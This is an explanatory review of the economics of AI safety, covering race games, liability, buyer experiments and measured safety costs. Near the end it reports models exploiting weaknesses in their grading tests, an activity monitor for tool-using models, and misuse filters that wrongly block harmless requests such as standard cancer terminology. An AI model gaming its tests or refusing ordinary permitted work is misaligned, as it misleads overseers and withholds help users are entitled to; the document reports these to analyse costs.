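Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so any safety the developer leaves out is missing from the final product. If the specialist must reach a minimum of 0.49, the developer can do nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to reach that level. The developer then saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in income. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the final product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and a higher one makes the product safer.

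In a model by Laufer and colleagues, a strict rule for both companies makes the product safer and both companies more profitable. Without the rule, each spends less because half the benefit of its spending goes to the other. With the rule, each can count on the other to do its part, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies call for regulation. Companies would have this motive even without a race between developers.

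In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for clients never lowers safety. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their cost curves and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Unlike theirs, his clients also already make up for whatever the developer leaves out, so a standard gives the developer no new opportunity to do less. Which model is more realistic therefore depends on whether a client can fix the developer's omissions. A travel agency can restrict its chatbot to questions about bookings, but it probably can't find every flaw in a model that somebody else trained.

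Both models assume that safety pays to some extent. In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, only safety brings in income. They also simulate a version in which customers pay for both performance and safety, and weak rules can backfire there too.

### How safety standards affect new competitors

Some companies face stricter expectations than others. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Safety vs. Performance* that a large developer risks more damage to its reputation than a newcomer does. Its many users are more likely to discover failures, and laws often place heavier duties on models trained with more computing power.

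In one model, an established company and a newcomer each train a simple statistical system, using part of their data to improve its performance and the rest to make it safe. The two goals partly conflict, so a company with a stricter safety standard gives up some performance. Customers choose the system that performs best.

The newcomer can then match the established company with much less data, though it needs about as much when the established company has little. Beyond a certain size, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much to keep up. This estimate uses a learning speed taken from research on language models. Eventually the newcomer needs no more data at all, because the safety standard limits the established company's performance even if it has unlimited data.

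The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards converge. When the gap between the best performance each standard allows is halved, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or 15 or more times as much once the gap is small. The newcomer also gains less when safe behavior and good performance mostly coincide.

Jagadeesan and colleagues see a benefit in easier market entry, because a few companies might otherwise dominate. But they warn that it can cause a race to the bottom, in which newcomers win customers by being less safe. Their result can't show whether customers would pay for safety, since they assume that customers choose on performance alone. It also doesn't show whether a newcomer would survive in the long run. A successful one would presumably attract the same scrutiny as the company it had caught up with.

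### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Even buyers who want safety may not pay for it if they can't recognise it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrates this problem with the used-car market. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so every car should be sold.

But only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth less than 1 to them, whose average quality is 0.5. A buyer values such a car at 0.75 on average and refuses to pay 1. At a lower price, owners withdraw the better cars among those still on offer, and the average remaining car is again worth less to a buyer than the price. Buyers therefore refuse every price, and nobody sells a car.

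The owners in this example can't change the quality of their cars, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend on safety and will probably skip some testing as a result. A careful developer's work raises buyers' opinion of AI systems in general, which also benefits its careless rivals.

A hypothetical AI system shows which remedies help. It costs $70 per customer to provide without safety testing and $105 with it. Without testing, the system causes an average of $40 of harm per customer. Testing prevents all of that harm for $35, a net benefit of $5 per customer. Buyers value a harmless system at $120 and pay as much as they think the product is worth to them.

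| Who suffers the harm, and what the remedy is | Profit, tested | Profit, untested |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, who can't tell which half of the systems on sale are tested | −$5 | $30 |
| Buyers, with a certificate for tested systems that costs $3 | $12 | $10 |
| Buyers, with a guarantee that repays their losses | $15 | $10 |
| Strangers, with the same certificate | $12 | $50 |
| Strangers, and the developer pays for all the harm | $15 | $10 |
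| Strangers, and the developer can pay for only a quarter of it | $15 | $40 |

In the first row, buyers pay $100, the average value of the two kinds of system. At that price testing loses money, so careful developers stop doing it. Once buyers realise this, they pay only $80, and the profit on an untested system falls to $10. If developers could prove that a tested system was safe, they would earn $15 on it.

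Akerlof lists certificates and guarantees among the remedies. A certificate solves the problem in the example if it costs less than $5 per customer. But buyers have to trust whoever issues it, and it covers only the dangers the tests can find. An audit of the developer has the same limits. Tsoy avoids these limits by assuming that regulators enforce their standards perfectly.

A guarantee works without anyone inspecting the system. If a developer promises to repay its customers' losses, leaving a system untested costs it $40 per customer in repayments, so testing becomes the cheaper choice. But a guarantee works only for losses that money can repair and that the developer can afford to repay. Akerlof's third remedy, the brand name, relies on customers who stop buying after a bad experience. That may put pressure on a developer whose chatbot gets bookings wrong every week, but it does little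 about a failure so rare that the next model is released before anyone has seen it.

None of these remedies creates a safety premium for protecting strangers. In the fourth row, buyers pay $120 for either system, so testing and the certificate raise the developer's costs by $38 without raising its revenue. A certificate could still help indirectly by giving courts, insurers and regulators a record of what the developer did.

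### Harm larger than a company's assets

Liability can give a developer a reason to protect strangers, but only up to the amount it can pay. In the last row of the table, the $40 harm per customer is an average over rare accidents, each four times as large as the company's assets. The developer therefore expects to pay only $10 per customer. Testing would become more profitable only if the developer expected to pay at least $35, or 87.5% of the harm.

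*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies companies and individuals that are "judgment proof", meaning they can't fully pay the damages they owe. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs its owners nothing more. A developer with $10 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $500 billion accident as an equally likely $50 billion one.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that the two rules create different incentives when the company can't pay in full.

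The earlier developer has $10 billion and could cause $50 billion of harm. If testing cuts the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%, it still saves the developer only $100 million under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that tests owes nothing, so testing saves it the whole expected payment of $200 million. Negligence therefore gives the stronger incentive here, but the saving is still less than the $300 million cost of the test. The court must also know what proper testing is and whether the developer did it, and an audit can supply evidence of both.

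Another option is to make developers hold more assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. In the example above, full insurance would cost $500 million on average for a developer that tests and $1 billion for one that doesn't. An insurer that can check whether a developer tests will charge accordingly, which gives the developer the same reason to test as society has. If it can't check, both developers pay the same premium, and each has less reason to test than it would without insurance because its own $10 billion is no longer at risk.

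A minimum asset requirement increases what a company can lose, but it may also exclude small companies that would have made worthwhile products. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the reverse situation, in which newcomers gain from weaker expectations.

Tsoy finds that moving liability from clients to the developer changes neither profits nor safety levels if the total penalty stays the same, because the developer passes its share on in higher fees. Adding new liability to what clients already pay increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't, the main effect is to make the product less profitable, and investment may fall. The first result assumes that both the client and the developer can pay. If a small client could never cover the damages, moving liability to a richer developer would mean that more of them could be collected.

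Full liability can also make a company too cautious, because the company pays for all of the harm from a new system while customers receive part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist times its release correctly when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it receives.

No liability rule works for a large enough catastrophe. Insurers have limited assets too, and after the worst outcomes there may be no court left to award damages. A requirement to test before release doesn't depend on how much the developer can pay afterwards, but someone still has to know which tests to require.

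## Experiments with racing players and with buyers

Researchers have begun to test the models' assumptions about developers and buyers in experiments with people. Some have volunteers play rival developers, while others ask what people would pay for an AI system that treats them more carefully.

### A race game with safe and unsafe moves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race between developers as a repeated game in which two players each choose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe player pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The faster player earns a little more in each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize, which the two split if they finish together. An unsafe player risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings, with probability p if it is unsafe in every round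 and p/2 if it is unsafe in half of them.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of players for this study, with no human participants. The players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose that an unsafe player moves 1.5 times as fast, p is 60%, and a safe player needs 100 rounds to win a prize of 100. Leaving out the smaller payments, the average earnings per round are:

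- **Both safe:** 0.50 each, because they share the prize after 100 rounds.
- **Both unsafe:** 0.30 each. They share the prize after 67 rounds, which would be worth 0.75 per round without the risk.
- **One unsafe:** 0.60 for the unsafe player, who takes the whole prize after 67 rounds but keeps it only 40% of the time, and nothing for the safe one.

A player earns more by choosing the unsafe option, whether the rival is safe (0.60 instead of 0.50) or unsafe (0.30 instead of nothing). But two unsafe players each earn less than two safe ones, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

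In short races, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at this speed, but the simulated players settle on safe play only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between those two values, a rule against unsafe play would leave the racers better off. Below 33%, both players benefit from speed, and Han and colleagues warn that such a rule would do harm. In long races, the earnings along the way outweigh the distant prize, and safe strategies win even when the risk is 60%.

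The 33% threshold is based only on the players' earnings. In one version of the model a disaster also hurts the other racers, but nobody outside the race loses anything. The warning against regulation therefore has little bearing on third-party safety.

### What people did when they played it

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a version of the game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up volunteers online and asked each to act as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. The points awarded each round also favored the unsafe option. An unsafe player got 2.4 points against a safe rival, who got 0.6. Two unsafe players got 2 points each, and two safe ones got 1 each.

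From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and then risked a setback that would erase everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose in proportion to the share of their moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see their rival's past moves and progress.

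The formulas in the paper give the following average earnings, in points, for players who never change their strategy:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10% there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose one strategy for the whole race does best by matching the rival. Choi and colleagues' model of a race driven by fear of missing out has the same structure, and players can escape that race if they trust each other.

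But players could also switch between safe and unsafe moves during the race, which made it harder to trust a rival to play safe. A single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% risk and raises the player's expected earnings from about 59 points to 99. A player who always played safe was therefore easy to exploit at every level of risk.

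Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting the data, the two researchers predicted that players facing a 90% risk would be safer than those facing 60%, and that a player's taste for gambling would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The higher figure at 10% is only weak evidence that risk matters, because the difference may partly come from who took part. The researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

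The unsafe shares are also not far from what players would produce by tossing a coin. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation matched the data best when its players responded only weakly to their earnings. Some of the unsafe play at 90% may therefore reflect confusion, or indifference to a £2 prize, as much as competitive pressure.

### Responses to a rival's moves and to falling behind

The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. They estimated how each choice depended on the previous round and on who was ahead. The table turns their coefficients into chances of an unsafe move. It takes 50% as the starting point for a player who is level with the rival after both have played safe, so only the differences between the cells carry information:

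| Moves in the last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

A rival's unsafe move had the largest effect. When the two players were level in the race, it raised the chance of an unsafe reply from 50% to 65% if the player had just played safe, and from 45% to 69% if the player had just played unsafe.

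The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less clear. After two safe moves, players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. After an unsafe move of their own, players who were ahead were more likely than those behind to make another. The effect after two safe moves is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out how the player began (p = 0.113).

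The evidence that players respond to a rival's unsafe move is also uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the effect is about half as large and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response may come from reckless players being paired by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the results as associations, not as proof that one move caused the next.

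Players' taste for gambling didn't predict unsafe play, so a game like this can show that unsafe play doesn't require people who love risk. The game also modestly supports the assumption, made in most race models, that competitors respond to one another's behavior. That response could also help a race to the top, since players were safer after a rival's safe move, and one player's restraint may have made the other more careful.

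The experiment cannot show how much competition adds to the danger, because every player had a rival. It also had no customers who might prefer a safer product, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. Companies have lawyers, shareholders and years to think, which may make them more careful than someone playing for £2. But each player saw immediately whether the rival had been safe, while a developer usually can't see how thoroughly a competitor has tested its next AI system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, finding out late makes restraint harder to sustain, so the game may understate that difficulty.

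### What users say they would pay for privacy

Researchers can study what buyers value by asking people what they would pay or by having them spend real money. Asking can cover products that don't exist yet, but respondents lose nothing by exaggerating how much they value something like privacy.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. The survey included a discrete-choice experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the features and prices of products and infer from people's choices how much they value each feature. Respondents saw six pairs of imaginary monthly plans and, for each pair, chose one plan or neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans reviewed the user's conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether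 the answers contained sponsored content.

An extra dollar a month made respondents about one percentage point less likely to pick a plan. A promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely to pick it, so the promise was worth roughly as much as an $11 discount. Zou also asked for the main reason behind each choice:

| Feature | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
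| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive and $15.24 for tasks they considered highly sensitive. The value of avoiding training also rose, from $2.42 to $4.35, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed flat. Random clicking would not have produced this pattern, so the ranking probably reflects real preferences.

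The dollar amounts are less reliable. Each is the effect of a feature divided by the effect of a dollar, and people who aren't spending money may give too little weight to the price. If a dollar mattered twice as much to them in a real purchase, every value in the table would be half as large and the ranking would stay the same. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that the amounts are too high. Participants said what they would pay each month for AI agents that handle various parts of life, and the highest median was $8.99, for help at work. It would be odd if people valued the absence of human reviewers more than a whole service, though the two studies involved different people and different products.

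The past behavior of Zou's respondents also fits the lower figures better. More than 80% were concerned about how developers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they typed, so they could hardly reward a developer for not doing it. Respondents who knew took more steps to protect themselves, and knowing predicted those steps more strongly than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale did.

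All three features concern how the developer treats its customer's data and attention. None of them makes the assistant less likely to give dangerous advice or protects anyone other than the customer. In experiments on flattering chatbots, users didn't always choose safety even when it would have protected them directly.

The most valuable feature in the study, privacy from human review, could conflict with third-party safety. A developer that has people read suspicious conversations may catch a user who is planning a fraud, but many harmless users would pay to keep their conversations from being read. Business customers have similarly objected to having their data stored. Zou's question didn't explain why anyone would review the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether users would accept review to prevent harm.

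### Does trust bring in more customers?

A reputation for safety might help a developer even if buyers would not pay extra for particular protections. Anthropic markets itself on safety, and Zou asked people to rank its assistant, Claude, and other companies' assistants by trust. Claude ranked above ChatGPT for 59% of the respondents who ranked both, and above Gemini for 66% of those who ranked both.

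Despite this trust, Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Among Claude's users, 34% had a paid plan, compared with 32% for ChatGPT and 18% for Gemini. This could be a sign of a safety premium, but Claude was also the main assistant for a third of coding tasks, so many of these customers may be paying for its skill at programming.

It is also unclear whether trust attracts customers or comes from using the product. Of the people who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou notes that a single survey can't separate these two explanations.

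*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that each step up in trust in AI raised the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for it by about 50%. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant effect on how much they would pay. If this holds for particular developers as well as for AI in general, a reputation for safety would bring a developer more paying customers but would not let it charge each of them more.

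### Bids for a data-security label

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 610 participants made choices with real money at stake. Each chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised, with 50 coins worth a dollar. Choosing the personalised basket meant sharing personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise the price of a later purchase by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

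Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee them an AI system with no leaks in a second round. The computer drew a price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Because bids didn't affect the price, the best strategy was to bid exactly what the label was worth to them.

The personalised basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one, which carried no risk of a leak, so it made no sense to pay more than 15 coins (30 cents) for the label. Participants who had used the AI system in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had expected the first group to bid less, because it had already accepted the risk. They conclude that people will pay for data security if they can trust the label, and that verified protection need not put a company at a disadvantage.

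The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that participants paid mostly to avoid a financial loss and only a little for privacy itself. In a comparison group, the data never leaked, but users of the AI system risked a random surcharge as large as the loss from a leak. Participants in that group bid about as much to avoid the surcharge as the others did to avoid a leak. The bids were also close to 15 coins, the middle of the permitted range and the average that random bidding would produce.

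Participants did raise their bids after learning that their data had leaked, by about 3 or 4 coins (6 or 7 cents) depending on the type of data. Those who learned that they had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs.

Uncertainty had a larger effect on demand. When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half of them used the AI system, whether the loss came from a leak or from the random surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% used it if they risked the surcharge, 42% if they risked a leak of data about their preferences, and 34% if the data included their age, gender and income. A company that could prove how rarely its systems leak might therefore gain customers, even if none of them would pay a higher price.

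This is a small version of Akerlof's problem, in which buyers who can't judge quality stay away, and the label is one of his remedies. But Erlei and colleagues used a label that was always accurate. They note that real privacy labels are often wrong and that real leaks may cause harm years later, so they treat their result as an upper limit on what a label can achieve.

### Avoiding harm compared with other principles

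Privacy also mattered most to users in a study that compared it with safety. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, gave 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia 11 choices between two AI systems. Each system came with four of the 11 principles that appear most often in published guidelines on AI ethics. Some respondents imagined the system helping to diagnose and treat them, some imagined it assessing their loan application, and others imagined it teaching them.

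Avoiding harm came fifth, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust, but the differences are small. The results imply that 56% of people would choose a system that promises privacy over an otherwise identical one that promises solidarity, the least popular principle. The figure for avoiding harm is 54%.

Averages hide a minority with strong views. Carroll and colleagues divided their respondents into four groups according to their choices:

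- **Ethically disengaged (47%):** almost indifferent to every principle except a slight preference for responsibility.
- **Balanced moderates (32%):** mild preferences for most principles, led by fairness.
- **Privacy-centric (13%):** a strong preference for privacy.
- **Safety conscious (8%):** a very strong preference for avoiding harm. In the comparison with solidarity, 89% of this group would choose the system that promises to avoid it.

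Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group leaves ethics to regulators. But respondents who had stopped concentrating would have given similar answers, and the only attention check came at the start, too early to catch them. The smallest group is more useful to a company, which could build a business on 8% of a large market if those customers could recognise a safer product and would pay for it. The experiment can't show whether they would pay, because none of the systems had a price.

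The study also doesn't separate harm to users from harm to others. Avoiding harm mattered much more to respondents who imagined being patients, and less to those who imagined applying for a loan, which suggests respondents were thinking mainly about their own safety. The two least popular principles were sustainability and solidarity, which largely benefit other people.

An older study from Germany suggests the same. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) asked more than 1,000 people to choose between personal AI assistants. Respondents hardly cared how much energy an assistant used, which mostly affects other people. They valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small extra cost was enough to cancel that advantage. The study predates ChatGPT, so its respondents had little experience of the products people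 buy today.

A more recent study, *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026), also found that other considerations outweigh data protection. It tested interest in five uses of chatbots, from office work to romance, among 1,989 Americans. Privacy affected demand, but the chatbot's purpose mattered most, and making it free raised interest sharply.

### No price yet for protecting strangers

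None of these experiments measures how much more a buyer would pay for an AI system that is less likely to harm other people, which is the safety premium that matters most to the argument about catastrophic risk. A search of the research literature and the wider web found no study in which buyers of AI assistants put a price on other people's safety or on a lower risk of catastrophe.

PBS's *People want self driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians* describes the nearest evidence, a survey of nearly 2,000 people about accidents in which a self-driving car must endanger either its passengers or pedestrians. A majority picked cars that would protect them as passengers. The scenarios included no prices and forced respondents to choose between their own lives and those of strangers. A customer who picks a safer chatbot gives up far less, perhaps a few dollars or a little helpfulness,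 so the survey probably makes buyers look more selfish than they would be in an ordinary purchase.

Economists have calculated that avoiding an AI catastrophe would be worth a great deal. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, under the assumptions it tests, a planner acting for society would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

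These calculations estimate what society should be willing to pay, and they don't predict what anyone would add to a monthly subscription. The two amounts differ because one customer can barely change the risk. If 100 million people switched to a more careful developer and together lowered the risk of a deadly catastrophe by one percentage point, each switch would lower it by one in ten billion. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth a tenth of a cent to the person who switches, but about $340,000 to the 340 million people in the United States combined.

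Some customers, though, may pay to avoid supporting a company they consider reckless. An experiment could measure how many would do so and how much they would pay, but the next large study may not. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a choice experiment with about 5,000 Americans. They list the type of provider, performance, conditions of access and the monthly fee as features, but not safety.

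A paid test could use the method in *PRISM-X* (2026), where participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid covered the cost of providing it could buy access at that cost. A new test could offer two equally capable assistants, only one of which refuses to help with fraud. The bids would show whether anyone would pay extra for the assistant that refuses, or for the one that doesn't.

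## Measurements of what safety costs a developer

A safety measure can be worth taking even if buyers pay little for it, as long as it is cheap enough. Since 2025, researchers and developers have published figures for some drawbacks of safety measures, including the computing power they use, lost ability and delay.

### Computing power for safety research

Anthropic has given the most specific figure for research, reporting that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, went to safety. For research done by AI agents, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and evaluations as examples of the work counted as safety.

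The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also warns that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But a single week may be unusual. When a developer starts training a large new model, safety's percentage falls even if the safety teams carry on as before. Anthropic also did the counting itself, though it promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor the numbers.

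A stricter rule would probably give a lower figure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers count any work with a capability benefit as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. Their aim is to stop developers from passing off capability research as something else.

The 6% is safety's share of research computing alone. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 27 to 38% of its spending on computing. If all the rest went to research, safety research accounted for about 4% of total computing spending.

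Comparable figures from elsewhere are mostly promises or recommendations. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. The industry's computing power has grown so much that the same amount would be a far smaller share today. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares developers by what they publish, but commenters objected that developers publish little of their work on language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of unrelated science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

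How much does 6% slow a developer down? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If the number of capability researchers stays the same, the formula gives:

| Research computing used for safety | Loss of speed | Delay to a 12-month project |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 10 days |
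| 20% | 10% | 1.3 months |
| 33% | 17% | 2.4 months |

If the same share of researchers also worked on safety, the project would slow by that share, so 6% would delay it by about 23 days. The exponents are based on judgment, but Gan's model takes the square root of computing and gives almost the same result. In his 18-month scenario, moving each further percentage point of a lab's total computing from capability research to safety delays the finish by about three days.

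### Lower scores after safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at its job, a loss that researchers call the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers. One set of refusals followed a short, fixed thought, and the other followed long chains of reasoning. The table shows the models' scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test that requires PhD-level knowledge, and how often they gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions:

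| Model and type of refusal | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, short | 58.6% | 35.4% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1, reasoned | 58.6% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek, short | 55.6% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek, reasoned | 55.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO, short | 49.5% | 34.8% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| LIMO, reasoned | 49.5% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

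Training on short refusals made the models much safer but much less capable. The average score of s1.1 across GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63% to 32% with short refusals and to 56% with reasoned ones. With reasoned refusals, the DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA but became only slightly safer, while the LIMO model lost eight points and became no safer. The DeepSeek model's loss may have been small because a related DeepSeek model had written the training examples, so they resembled its own reasoning.

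A commercial developer could probably avoid much of this loss of ability. Huang and colleagues trained their models only on refusals, but a developer can mix in mathematics and coding problems to preserve those skills. Tsoy relies on such methods when he assumes that more safety data doesn't make a model less useful. The training took 15 minutes or less on eight chips, so it cost almost nothing to run.

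Other researchers have found smaller losses, or none. Huang and colleagues note that the creators of the reasoned refusals reported better reasoning on some tests after training on them, but Huang and colleagues' own experiment contradicts this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as shortening the reasoning in the training examples or leaving the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning unchanged. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

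In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models safer with no loss of general reasoning. Their models ranged from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each small step of training, the researchers calculated which change would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that would hurt reasoning. Suppose the best change for safety would raise one parameter by 3 and lower another by 1, but reasoning improves when the second one rises. The method raises the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged.

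This result is proven only for small steps, and each correction gives up part of the safety improvement. The model keeps its ability, but the developer pays for more computing because the method also needs reasoning problems to train on, several sample answers to each prompt, and another AI model to grade them.

### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety training makes a model more useful. A language model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant, because it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers correct this by training it to give answers people prefer. The same training can teach it to follow ordinary instructions and refuse dangerous ones. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage of training meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while "refining its reasoning capabilities".

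In recent alignment work, OpenAI is training its most capable models to be more honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting weaknesses in the tests that grade them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This directly benefits customers who buy a coding assistant, because a model that cheats on its tests may give them a program that doesn't work.

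Safety costs are difficult to separate from the rest of a training budget because some work makes a model both safer and more useful. If a developer would have paid for a $10 million project of this kind for its usefulness alone, the safety cost is zero. The common argument that safety-focused developers earn less is about work they would not do for their customers alone, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

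### Running costs and rerouted requests

Safeguards also cost money after training. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors its most advanced models when they use tools, such as to run code. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that running the models takes 20% more computing when they are monitored this way.

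OpenAI's safety monitoring mainly covers its own training and testing, so it raises the company's total computing bill by less than 20%. If it covered a quarter of all inference, for example, the total would rise by 5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring. If a developer spent $40 of every $100 in revenue on running its models for customers, monitoring all of that use in the same way would raise that spending to $48 and cut its margin from $60 to $52.

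Misuse filters check customers' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic's current filters, introduced in 2026, catch more dangerous prompts than the previous ones and cost much less to run, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Better engineering can therefore reduce the cost of filtering without making the model less safe.

But filters also stop harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for dangerous requests in areas such as hacking and biology. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that users soon complained of many false alarms. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the filters with standard cancer terminology.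 Understanding AI found that even the question "What is protein?" set them off, though Fable 5 later answered it normally.

The 5% includes requests that the filters were right to catch, so it isn't a rate of false alarms. The effect of rerouting also varies between customers. If the weaker model's answers are worth 20% less, rerouting 5% of sessions lowers the product's value to customers by only 1% on average. But a cancer researcher whose sessions all go to the weaker model loses the full 20% and may switch to a competitor. Customers may also leave over a safety rule, such as one that requires the developer to store their data for 30 days.

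Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced AI models, without telling them. Researchers objected that this would make it impossible to test the model fairly, and by the next evening Anthropic had promised to reroute such requests openly. Anthropic could have avoided this part of the cost by being open from the start.

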